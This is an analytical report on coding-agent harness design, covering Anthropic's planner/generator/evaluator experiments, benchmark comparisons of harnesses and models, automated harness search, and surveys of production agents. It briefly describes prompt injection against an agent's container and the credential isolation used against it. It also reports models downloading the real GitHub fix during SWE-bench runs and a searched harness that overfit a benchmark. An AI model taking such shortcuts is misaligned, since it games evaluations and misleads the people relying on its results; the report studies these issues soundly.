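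A game that ignores the controls is broken no matter who judges it, so the difference between these two runs is real. It's less clear that the three-agent design caused it. The harness cost about 22 times as much, so Rajasekaran could have run the single agent about 22 times for the same money and kept the best program. A cheaper alternative would have been to tell the single agent that play mode didn't work and let it continue. The article doesn't report trying either, and it gives only one run of each system.

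The record of bugs is better evidence of the evaluator's own value. In one case, the server failed when asked to reorder animation frames because it tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. Prabaker said this kind of mistake passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, so somebody had to use the program to find it.

Rajasekaran had to rewrite the evaluator's prompt over several rounds before it was this useful, each time reading its logs for judgments that seemed wrong. In early runs it found real problems, but then judged them minor and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious cases. A team that copies the three-agent design without this tuning may get an evaluator that approves nearly everything.

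Prabaker added that the team had tried showing the evaluator the generator's reasoning but preferred not to, because the evaluator could pick up the generator's misplaced confidence.

### Taking the harness apart

The harness was slow and expensive, so Rajasekaran tried to simplify it. The first attempt cut it back radically, but the result didn't match the original, and it became hard to tell which parts had mattered. Rajasekaran had also tried some new ideas at the same time, so the failure can't be blamed on the cuts alone. The account is still useful because people who write about simplifying their agents rarely report failed attempts.

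Rajasekaran then switched to removing one part at a time, starting with the sprints. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and the new model could keep a long build on track without the harness dividing the work. The evaluator now checked the whole application after each build instead of one feature at a time.

| | November 2025 | March 2026, first version | March 2026, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
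| Model | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| Context | Reset between sessions | One session with compaction | One session with compaction |
| Plan | Initializer's list of features | Planner's specification | Planner's specification |
| Division of the work | One feature per session | One feature per sprint | Left to the generator |
| Checking | By the agent that wrote the code | By the evaluator, after each sprint | By the evaluator, after each full build |

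Dropping the resets was tool reduction in the broad sense because it removed context-handling code. Dropping the sprints was a limited control transfer because the model now decided how to divide the building work, but planning still came first and evaluation last.

The planner stayed because without it the generator started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator became less useful with the move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.5, the generator could barely manage the builds, so the evaluator found important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of the same work correctly by itself, so checking that work wasted money. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth paying for only when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably.

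### The music program

To test the simplified harness, Rajasekaran asked for a browser program for composing, recording and mixing music. The run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70:

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
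| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

The generator worked for over two hours without sprints and produced a program that looked good. But the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, the instruments had no control panels, and the effects had no visual editors. The specification required all of these features. After the second build, the record button still didn't record, and users couldn't split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge.

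The three evaluations cost $10.39, or about 8% of the total, but the problems the evaluator reported led to two more builds costing $42.77. Together, the evaluations and extra builds made up about 43% of the bill. Most of this money went to features that the specification required, so it was arguably well spent, but a team that budgets only for the evaluator's own tokens will underestimate the cost of using one.

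The finished program had a working timeline, mixer and playback controls, and its built-in agent could put together a short piece of music. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could confirm that the controls worked but not that the music was good. Prabaker said people who listened to the music thought it was poor.

The $200 figure is for a game maker built with Opus 4.5 and the $124.70 figure is for a music program built with Opus 4.6, so the difference doesn't show how much removing sprints saved. Prabaker didn't present them as a matched comparison either. To measure the effect of sprints, someone would have to run Opus 4.6 with and without them on the same request, preferably several times. Rajasekaran may have done something like this privately, but the article gives no scores for any single removal.

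Opus 4.6 was much more capable than the model it replaced. Wilson said in the talk that the length of task a model can complete half the time with a minimal harness had risen from roughly four hours to twelve with Opus 4.6. The figures come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and refer to how long the task would take a human expert. A model that much better could have made several parts of the harness unnecessary, or might have built a good music program without any of them. Rajasekaran doesn't report a single-agent run with Opus 4.6 that would settle this.

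Rajasekaran both designed the harness and was the main judge of the results. The evaluator had been tuned to match Rajasekaran's preferences, so its approval isn't an independent check on that judgment. Prabaker said the evaluator's scores help track progress within a product but aren't very comparable between products.

Removing one part at a time can also miss that two parts back each other up. The planner's list of features may now do some of what the sprints did. If so, removing the sprints is harmless only as long as the planner stays. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using a harness in which researchers can vary planning, tools and context management independently, across models and budgets, while keeping the rest fixed.

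The demonstrations also cover a narrow kind of work. Wilson said the full pattern mainly suits new projects, because an existing application has its own technology and conventions, unless a team customizes and tests the pattern heavily. When asked about production use, Prabaker didn't name an internal tool that the harness had built from start to finish, but said Anthropic had reused parts of the approach, such as having one agent fix a bug and another check the fix.

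### Parts that don't make up for the model

Rajasekaran justifies the removals on the principle that every part of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do, which Anthropic repeated in its April guidance. The principle describes the resets and the sprints well. Anthropic also opens its account of Managed Agents, a service launched in 2026 that runs long tasks for customers, with this principle, but it doesn't describe much of that service.

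The first version kept the harness, the session record and the files Claude was working on for a task in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost. If a session got stuck, engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a network fault or a dead container. To find out, they had to open a shell inside a machine that often held a customer's data.

Anthropic then separated the harness from the sandbox where Claude works and from the session, a log of everything that has happened. If a sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can try again in a new sandbox. If the harness crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event, much as LangGraph resumes from a checkpoint. A perfect model would need this recovery system as much as a weak one, because neither could retrieve work from a failed server.

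The log also helps manage context, because the harness can still fetch earlier parts of it after compaction, such as the events just before a particular action. A bad guess about what to keep therefore does less damage, whichever model is running.

The principle works in reverse for security. In the first version, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as passwords and access tokens. An attacker who hid instructions in something Claude read (prompt injection) only had to get Claude to look in its own container. A common precaution is to give each token very limited powers. Anthropic points out that this relies on Claude being unable to do much harm with a limited token, an assumption that becomes less safe as Claude gets smarter.

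Anthropic therefore keeps the tokens where code in the sandbox can't reach them. For code repositories, the service uses the token while setting up the sandbox, so Claude can then download and upload changes without handling it. For many outside tools, the tokens stay in a separate vault. Claude sends its request to an intermediary program, which gets the right token from the vault and calls the tool. This separation becomes more important as models improve, unlike the resets, which better models made pointless.

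Other parts exist to save time, regardless of what the model can do. When every session had its own container, Claude couldn't start until the container was ready, even for a task that never used it. Now the harness creates a container only when Claude needs one. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first piece of output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

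The single container in Anthropic's old design did reflect a weakness of the model, because earlier models couldn't keep track of several working environments. Once models could, the company built a harness that lets one agent use many. In this case a better model led to a more complex harness. Rajasekaran would probably accept that, since the March article argues that useful harness designs change as models improve and don't simply disappear.

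The principle is easier to defend if it covers only code that helps the model think, which is also the code the bitter lesson is about. Anthropic comes close to this narrower version in its April article on harness design, where it says harnesses also enforce security, limit costs and shape what the user sees. A team can sort its code by asking whether each part would still be necessary with a perfect model. If it would, a new model release is not a reason to delete it.

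Much of the engineering goes into this kind of lasting code. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a shell script and a JSON file. Osmani thinks most of what Anthropic and Google have added makes the same pattern recoverable, secure and easy to observe.

### Later models

The separate evaluator has since become a product feature. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "outcomes". A developer writes a rubric describing a good result, a grader with its own context window checks the work against it, and the agent tries again if the work falls short. Anthropic reports that this raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. This pattern fits Rajasekaran's view of when an evaluator is worth the money.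 The 10-point gain is only the best case, though, and Anthropic doesn't report what the extra attempts cost.

In July, Anthropic made a much larger cut to Claude Code's instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic replaced an instruction to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line, with an instruction to match the surrounding code. Older models had needed the strict rule because their comments were often wrong.

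The 80% figure overstates how much guidance Anthropic gave up, because the company moved its instructions for code review and verification into skills. A coding evaluation may also miss some losses, such as comments that annoy the code's maintainer, if it checks only whether the program works. The same article still recommends giving rubrics to separate verifier agents, so Anthropic was cutting its instructions to the model while keeping a separate check on the work.

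## Comparisons that hold the model fixed and change the harness

Rajasekaran changed the model and the harness together, as most teams do when they rebuild an agent, so either change could explain the result. To separate the two effects, a team needs to score both the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses.

### Two models in two harnesses

The benchmark CORE-Bench provides all four scores. Its tasks give an agent the code and data behind a scientific paper, and the agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. The benchmark's developers normally test models in CORE-Agent, a harness they wrote for these tasks with a library from Hugging Face. In December 2025 they published scores for Claude Code as well, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

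| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | 14 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | 18 points |
| Gain from the model | 11 points | 15 points | |

A team that moved from Sonnet 4 in CORE-Agent to Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code would see its score rise by 29 points. Changing only the model would have added 11 points, and changing only the harness would have added 14. The other 4 come from the combination, because Claude Code helped the newer model more than the older one:

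29 = 11 (model) + 14 (harness) + 4 (combination)

If the team credited the whole gain to its new harness, it would be claiming about twice the harness's own effect. Even the 4-point difference is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a test of 45 tasks, and on a test that size, 4 points is two tasks and could easily be chance.

The combination of model and harness matters far more with the Opus models. Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and almost 10 points less in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. A team that started with Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent would have lost 9 points by changing only the model and almost 10 by changing only the harness, so it would have rejected both changes if it had tested them one at a time. Making both changes together would have gained 27 points, about 46 more than the sum of their separate effects, so it makes little sense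 to ask what share of the gain belongs to the harness.

The developers offer two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but held back stronger ones. The second would follow from Anthropic's principle about outdated assumptions. Running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without those instructions would test this explanation, but the developers don't report doing so.

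Claude Code is not the minimal option here, so its win over a research harness doesn't show that a team should delete code.

The developers later raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code to 95% after accepting eight answers that the grading program had wrongly rejected and dropping a task whose data was no longer online. The 95% isn't comparable with CORE-Agent's 42%, because the developers describe checking only the Claude Code answers by hand.

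### Specialized and general harnesses

The same group runs a larger project that compares models, harnesses and benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a harness built for that benchmark with a generalist harness that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark.

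CORE-Agent beat the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench, and SWE-agent beat it in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the first result and 0.006 for the second. Even the second result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because some of the 12 comparisons use the same model at different reasoning settings, so they aren't independent. The generalist cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

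These results are evidence against reducing the number of tools for the models of 2025, at least where accuracy matters more than cost. They don't show whether the specialized tools or the specialized prompts made the difference. They also went out of date quickly. CORE-Agent was ahead in most of these tests, but with Opus 4.5 it scored 36 points lower than Claude Code.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested two harnesses for web browsing. Claude models did better with Browser Use's open-source agent, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. A developer who tested only one company's models would have picked the wrong harness for the other's. Browser Use with Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, and their accuracy was within two points. Because the models differed too, the gap in cost can't be attributed to the harness alone.

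Kapoor and colleagues had planned a third comparison, on customer-service tasks for an airline. After paying for the runs, they found that the specialized agent's prompt contained examples from the benchmark, so they had to discard the agent.

### METR tests Claude Code and Codex

METR normally uses two in-house harnesses to estimate the length of tasks a model can complete. Critics suspected that the estimates understated what the models could do in the products their makers had spent years tuning. METR published a test of this in February 2026.

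METR's simpler harness, named after ReAct, is a plain model loop. Its other harness, Triframe, puts workflow code around every action. One model call gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, several more rate the proposals, and the program carries out only the best-rated one. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks.

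METR compared the scores using a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the results and recalculates the scores. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe looked somewhat better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

METR also read runs in which the commercial harnesses did badly. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it used most of its limited number of queries in a script that didn't print the answers. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, so a user could have stepped in.

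The comparison has some limits. METR's connections to Claude Code and Codex were rough, and it thinks better prompts could moderately improve their results. It tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI made for Codex. Preliminary results also suggest that METR had paired each model with whichever of its own harnesses suited it better, which gives METR's harnesses a small advantage. Token limits probably didn't hold the products back, since raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

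With Opus 4.5, Claude Code performed on par with a plain loop in METR's evaluation but scored 36 points higher than CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench. The tasks differ, but together the results suggest that CORE-Agent reduced Opus 4.5's performance more than Claude Code improved it.

### Loops against fixed plans

Most comparisons of harnesses set one model loop against another, so they have little bearing on control transfer. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested different structures. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 questions:

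- ReAct, a plain loop.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which one role divides up the task, a second carries out the parts, and a third reviews the progress.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using any tools, and a fresh prompt then carries it out.

On GAIA's harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% in planner-actor-rater, a 28-point gap that was the largest in the study. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 also gained about 20 points from planner-actor-rater. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained too, but their gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Of the three Anthropic models, Opus depended most on the harness on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend on it less.

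Three features of the study weaken this apparently strong evidence for structure over loops. First, the plain loop had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the two structured harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with the loop therefore measure structure and tools together. The browser may also partly explain why the loop averaged 22 tool calls on a hard question, while planner-then-executor averaged only 6.4.

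Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off to control costs. A separate planning call makes the model think before it acts, which a reasoning model would do anyway, so the structured harnesses may have provided a benefit that developers can get by turning reasoning mode on.

The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a fault in how Anthropic's web-fetching service reported errors. The fault mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the structured harnesses. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points. Excluding them is reasonable, but it overstates the structured harnesses' performance if the questions that needed the most web pages were also the hardest. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

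The structures also didn't help everywhere. On the easier questions, Opus did about as well in the loop as it did with them. Haiku scored only 22.6% on those questions when it had to write a plan first, even though Starace had expected smaller models to need more help. On the hard questions, Gemini did best when it had to write a plan first, getting 86% right for 23 cents per correct answer.

### Rerunning the same harness

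When two harnesses differ by five points, the difference may be luck, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) accounted for this by also rerunning each model with nothing changed. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source agent OpenCode. They cut off internet access because, in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

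The 45 hardest tasks, which human experts would need more than an hour to solve, should give a good harness the most room to help. The table shows how many of them four of the models solved, with repeated runs separated by commas:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
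| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |

No harness was consistently best. Switching harnesses typically changed the result of 13% of the hard tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%.

On 445 other tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. The 90% confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about 1.2 points either way. This is the best evidence so far on tool reduction in coding agents, because the two harnesses differ so much in their tools and context handling. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, which Liu and Han cite, similarly found that capable models do as well with only bash, at lower cost. Both results apply to public bug-fixing tasks and don't measure permissions, crash recovery or other things that a product's users pay for.

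Liu and Han did find real effects in particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. When a reply hits the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue and OpenCode doesn't, which likely explains the gap. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

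Liu and Han also tested Opus 5 in Claude Code with the file-editing tools removed, with the shell removed, and with a version from a year earlier. Each change left the score on the hard tasks within one task of the normal runs. With 45 tasks, though, the test would miss a real difference of 13 points about half the time, so it can't show that the changes were harmless. Vercel's test had only five questions, so it could show hardly anything about accuracy.

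### What the harness does to the bill

Cost often differed much more than accuracy did. On the hard tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode without a detectable gain, while Opus 5.5 cost nearly the same in every harness. Claude Code starts every model call with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

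However, a short prompt doesn't guarantee low token use. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code. Because mini-SWE-agent never shortens its history, it used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* reports a similar pattern for Claude Code, Codex and Pi. imec, a research institute, ran two open models on 64 coding tasks, and every combination solved between 28 and 33 of them. With GLM-5.3-Flash, renting the hardware for the whole set cost about $23 with Codex and $45 with either of the others.

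Pi's figures leave out runs in which one or two of its agents kept getting stuck, repeating the same text until imec's software stopped them after four hours. A step limit, which Zechner left out of Pi, might have ended these runs sooner. Claude Code, the larger product, also had an expensive fault. In one release, the share of input that the model could reuse from its cache fell from about 97% to 30%.

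*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the vendors' own harnesses with LangChain's Deep Agents. Deep Agents runs on LangGraph, so the comparison is useful evidence about removing libraries. The 80 tasks came mostly from private company code that the models couldn't have seen in training. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in Deep Agents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in Deep Agents. A framework evidently doesn't have to make an agent much worse, although with so few tasks the Opus result is compatible with Deep Agents being up to 10 points better or 7.5 points worse.

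The small average difference for Opus combines two larger differences in opposite directions. Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse on the 61 tasks from company code and almost 24 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data and says a new study should test it.

Deep Agents appeared to cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus, but 58 runs on the Anthropic account ended without a usage record, and the missing spending could reverse the order. The paper's first version reported the wrong costs because Arjmandi's program treated all vendors' input token counts alike, although some include cached tokens and others don't.

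### Harnesses written by programs

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for better harness code. A coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of every harness tried so far and writes new ones, which the program then tests. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses, all with the same model. If harness code matters as much as many practitioners believe, the search should find improvements that last.

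On three text-classification tasks, the best harness found by the search scored 48.6% on questions kept out of the search, compared with 40.9% for the best one designed by people. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with a harness found this way, compared with 74.7% with Terminus-KIRA and 62.9% with Terminus 2, the two harnesses the search started from. But the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, so the program could have fitted its code to them.

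In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a similar program, described in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), with a much simpler use of the same budget. They ran the original harness five times on each task and let the model choose the best attempt. Averaged over three models on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench, the original harness scored 68.2% with one attempt and 72.3% with the best of five chosen by the model, while the automatically improved harness scored 67.4%. Any team that compares a costly new harness with a single run of its old one, as Rajasekaran did with the game maker, can't rule out that the old harness would do as well with the same budget.

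Wang and colleagues had better results when the program rewrote the harness for one long game at a time. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, this did 80% better than repeated attempts with a fixed harness. The games give detailed feedback as the agent plays, so the program has more to learn from than a pass or a fail.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided the gains from such searches into parts:

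gain = *T* + *O* + *G*

*T* is what the original harness gains when given the same amount of computation as the new one. *O* is what the new harness loses without its code that exploits quirks of the benchmark. *G* is the remainder, the most that could be a general improvement. In the 21 cases with a significant gain, overfitting (*O*) accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation (*T*) for 14%.

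In the most extreme case, the program was improving a harness for a very small model on ALFWorld, the household game from the ReAct paper. The harness grew from 66 lines to 503 and solved every task in the search without ever calling the model. It used a table of where each object usually is and a fixed recipe for each type of task. The search had turned a model loop into pure workflow code, which would fail if objects were moved from their usual places.

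An AI agent and a human reviewer decide which code counts as a shortcut, so the split between *O* and *G* is partly a matter of judgment. *G* made up more of the gain on SWE-bench, at least 54% in all five cases where the gain was significant. But two of those five harnesses did worse than the originals on tasks outside the search. Ding and colleagues found no gain on SWE-bench for Opus 4.8.

A better harness might let a model solve new problems, or only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested which was happening by giving models up to 128 attempts at each task. On a test of predicting criminal charges from the facts of a case, an optimized harness put a small model 16 points ahead of one from the same family with six times as many parameters when each had one attempt. With 64 attempts each,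 the larger model was 4 points ahead, so the harness had mostly helped the small model succeed more often on problems it could already solve sometimes.

A harness change can do more when it changes what information the model gets. One HotpotQA question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched twice but used the question as the second query, so in 128 attempts it never found the page about the producer, George Litto. The new harness searched for the name found in the first search and got the answer right 122 times. The original was a fixed two-step workflow with one badly designed step, and Kim and colleagues improved it without handing control to the model.

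### Why the results conflict

Results for one model in different harnesses range from no difference to dozens of points, partly because some tasks demand more of the harness than others. Context handling can't help much if the whole run fits easily in the context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, restricted the window to 20,480 tokens, a small fraction of what current models accept. With a harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent stalled, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. Such a tight limit may be routine for developers who run small local models, but it is rare for those with a million-token window.

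How much the harness matters also depends on the model's training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's runs lost as many as 29 points in another, while the same models without that training varied far less. Such training could explain the CORE-Bench result for Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's models don't always have a large advantage in Claude Code. Opus 5.5 did at most a few points better there than in the other harnesses, even though Liu and Han gave it every chance to do well.

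Developers also put very different amounts of work into each combination. In another study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Such work can also raise scores on public leaderboards. On Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues list Opus 4.6 at 58.0% in Claude Code and 81.8% in ForgeCode, but they couldn't reproduce ForgeCode's score from its published code. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, uses gaps of this size to argue that a score measures the whole system rather than the model. That is right, but the leaderboard can't show whether the gap comes from the harness's design or from months of tuning to the benchmark's 89 tasks.

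Using more tokens doesn't reliably raise the score either. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites two results for Opus 4.5 in which one harness used 256.9 million input tokens and scored 52.1%, while another used 3.9 million and scored 57.8%.

Some of the disagreement is noise. Earlier research cited by Liu and Han found that ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by as much as 6 points, and many published gains are smaller than that. In Liu and Han's own first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

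## Teams that kept fixed workflows or went back to them

Companies that rebuild an agent around a loop often write about it, but teams whose fixed workflows still work have little to announce. Published accounts of rewrites therefore can't show how common the change is. A survey that reaches both kinds of team is more likely to show this.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers from 306 people who build agents, all collected between April and November 2025. The researchers began by interviewing their own contacts at large technology companies and expanded the group from there. Fifteen of the 20 teams belonged to late-stage or mature organizations. The researchers distributed the survey through a Berkeley course on agents, two industry events and social media. The main results cover only the 86 surveyed systems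 that were in production or a pilot, and because every question was optional, some results rest on fewer than 30 answers.

| Finding | Where it comes from | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | Survey, 60 answers | 68% |
| It takes fewer than five | Survey, 60 answers | 47% |
| The team defined the sequence of tasks in advance | Interviews | 16 of 20 |
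| The team uses no third-party framework | Interviews | 17 of 20 |
| The team uses a framework | Survey, 29 answers | 61% |

The two interview figures are compatible because a team can remove a framework and keep its workflow, as the refund shop's engineers could. At least 13 of the 20 teams must have worked without a framework and still not let the model choose the sequence of steps, since 16 + 17 − 20 = 13. Two teams had started with frameworks such as CrewAI and dropped them before production. Teams wrote their own code because it fitted their internal systems better, because the core of an agent is short, and sometimes because company policy banned outside libraries.

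Framework use was more common in the survey than in the interviews. With so few survey answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, but even 40% is well above the 3 in 20 from the interviews. The most likely explanation is that the two samples contain different kinds of people. A mature company has the resources to write its own agent code, while someone who heard about the survey on a course may not.

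The short runs are weaker evidence of "static workflows" than Pan and colleagues suggest, because a model loop that chooses eight steps for itself and then asks for approval also counts as a run of at most ten steps. The 16 of 20 teams are more direct evidence, though even they leave the model some freedom. One of them automates the work clinicians do to get an insurer's approval for treatment. Its agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but it works by itself within each stage.

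### Why they fixed the order

Teams rarely kept or returned to fixed workflows because of cost. The interviewed teams mostly used the strongest models they could get, because the models cost little compared with the wages of nurses and senior engineers. Slow responses were often acceptable too. In the survey, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, since a person would take far longer to do the same job.

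Voice agents have to respond quickly because callers won't wait. Teams that needed to limit delay commonly set a maximum number of steps or model calls. One team also built a database of common requests and the tool calls that answer each one. When a new request resembles a stored one, the program runs the stored calls instead of using the model to generate them. This cut response times by orders of magnitude.

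Most teams fixed the order of steps because they wanted reliable behavior and had no quick way to detect a mistake. The insurance team learns of some errors only when money is lost or a patient's approval comes late. By contrast, a coding agent can compile its program and run the tests within minutes. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a set plan. That agent upgraded software inside a sandbox, and automated tests checked its work. Such quick checks may be a large part of why many of the best-known successes with loops are coding agents.

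The study covers systems that reached users, so it can't show that fixed workflows are more likely to succeed. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, agents ran for more steps. Teams may tighten control before release, or the more ambitious agents may never get released. The fieldwork also ended in November 2025. The models the teams named were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and newer models have since surpassed them all.

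Later surveys are larger but ask about other things:

- LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* has 1,340 responses from late 2025. It reports that 57% of respondents have agents in production, but not whether code or a model picks the next step.
- Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026) covers 554 people. Temporal sells software for running workflows, and it asked which such tools they use and what holds them back. The most common complaint, from 35.7%, was keeping track of state.
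- Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* finds that 57% of organizations use agents for "multi-stage workflows". That means business processes with several stages, which a loop can carry out as well as a graph can.
- *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines 6,003 public workflows from n8n. Everyone in that sample had already chosen a workflow tool.

PPC Land's *Agentic AI is already in production* reports a survey in which only 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval. Model loops can also require human approval, so this figure doesn't show what share of deployed agents run on fixed workflows in 2026, and that share remains unknown.

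### Salesforce puts some steps back into code

Pan and colleagues anonymized their cases. The clearest named example is Vivint, a home-security company that used Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents, in customer service. Vivint's agents were supposed to send satisfaction surveys. According to Windows Report's *Salesforce Moves Away From LLM Use Over Enterprise AI Reliability Concerns*, they did so inconsistently, and Salesforce replaced the model's decision with a fixed trigger.

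*What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* reports that other customers found models began to skip steps when given more than eight instructions. Agents also drifted from their task when users asked distracting questions. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a Salesforce marketing executive, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." Holmes and McLaughlin first reported the story in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*.

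Madhav, speaking for Salesforce, told the news site Salesforce Ben that 90% consistency is not acceptable in financial services or healthcare. If the refund shop gets 1,000 refund requests a day and its agent skips the policy check in a tenth of them, the shop makes 100 unchecked decisions a day and doesn't know which ones they are. In Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025), Xu of Salesforce says an agent can't be used at scale if it holds a sensible conversation but doesn't first verify who the customer is.

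These are good reasons to put particular steps into code, but weaker reasons to fix the whole conversation. The program can withhold the account tools until the customer passes an identity check, and it can send a survey whenever a case closes. Between the check and the survey, the model can still choose its own steps. Salesforce's product seems to work roughly this way. The company's *Why LLMs Need Script to Scale* describes a hybrid in which one feature gives the agent a map of the process and another, Agent Script, adds programmed controls. Some headlines overstated this as a retreat from language models.

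Salesforce also has a commercial interest here. Xu contrasted Agentforce with agents that customers get from "the big LLM companies", and Agent Script is a reason to pay Salesforce instead. The 90% looks like a round number chosen for the argument rather than a measured rate. The Vivint story is believable, because a missing survey is easy to notice and adding a trigger is an obvious fix, but it's an anecdote without a before-and-after figure.

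### Small loops inside ordinary code

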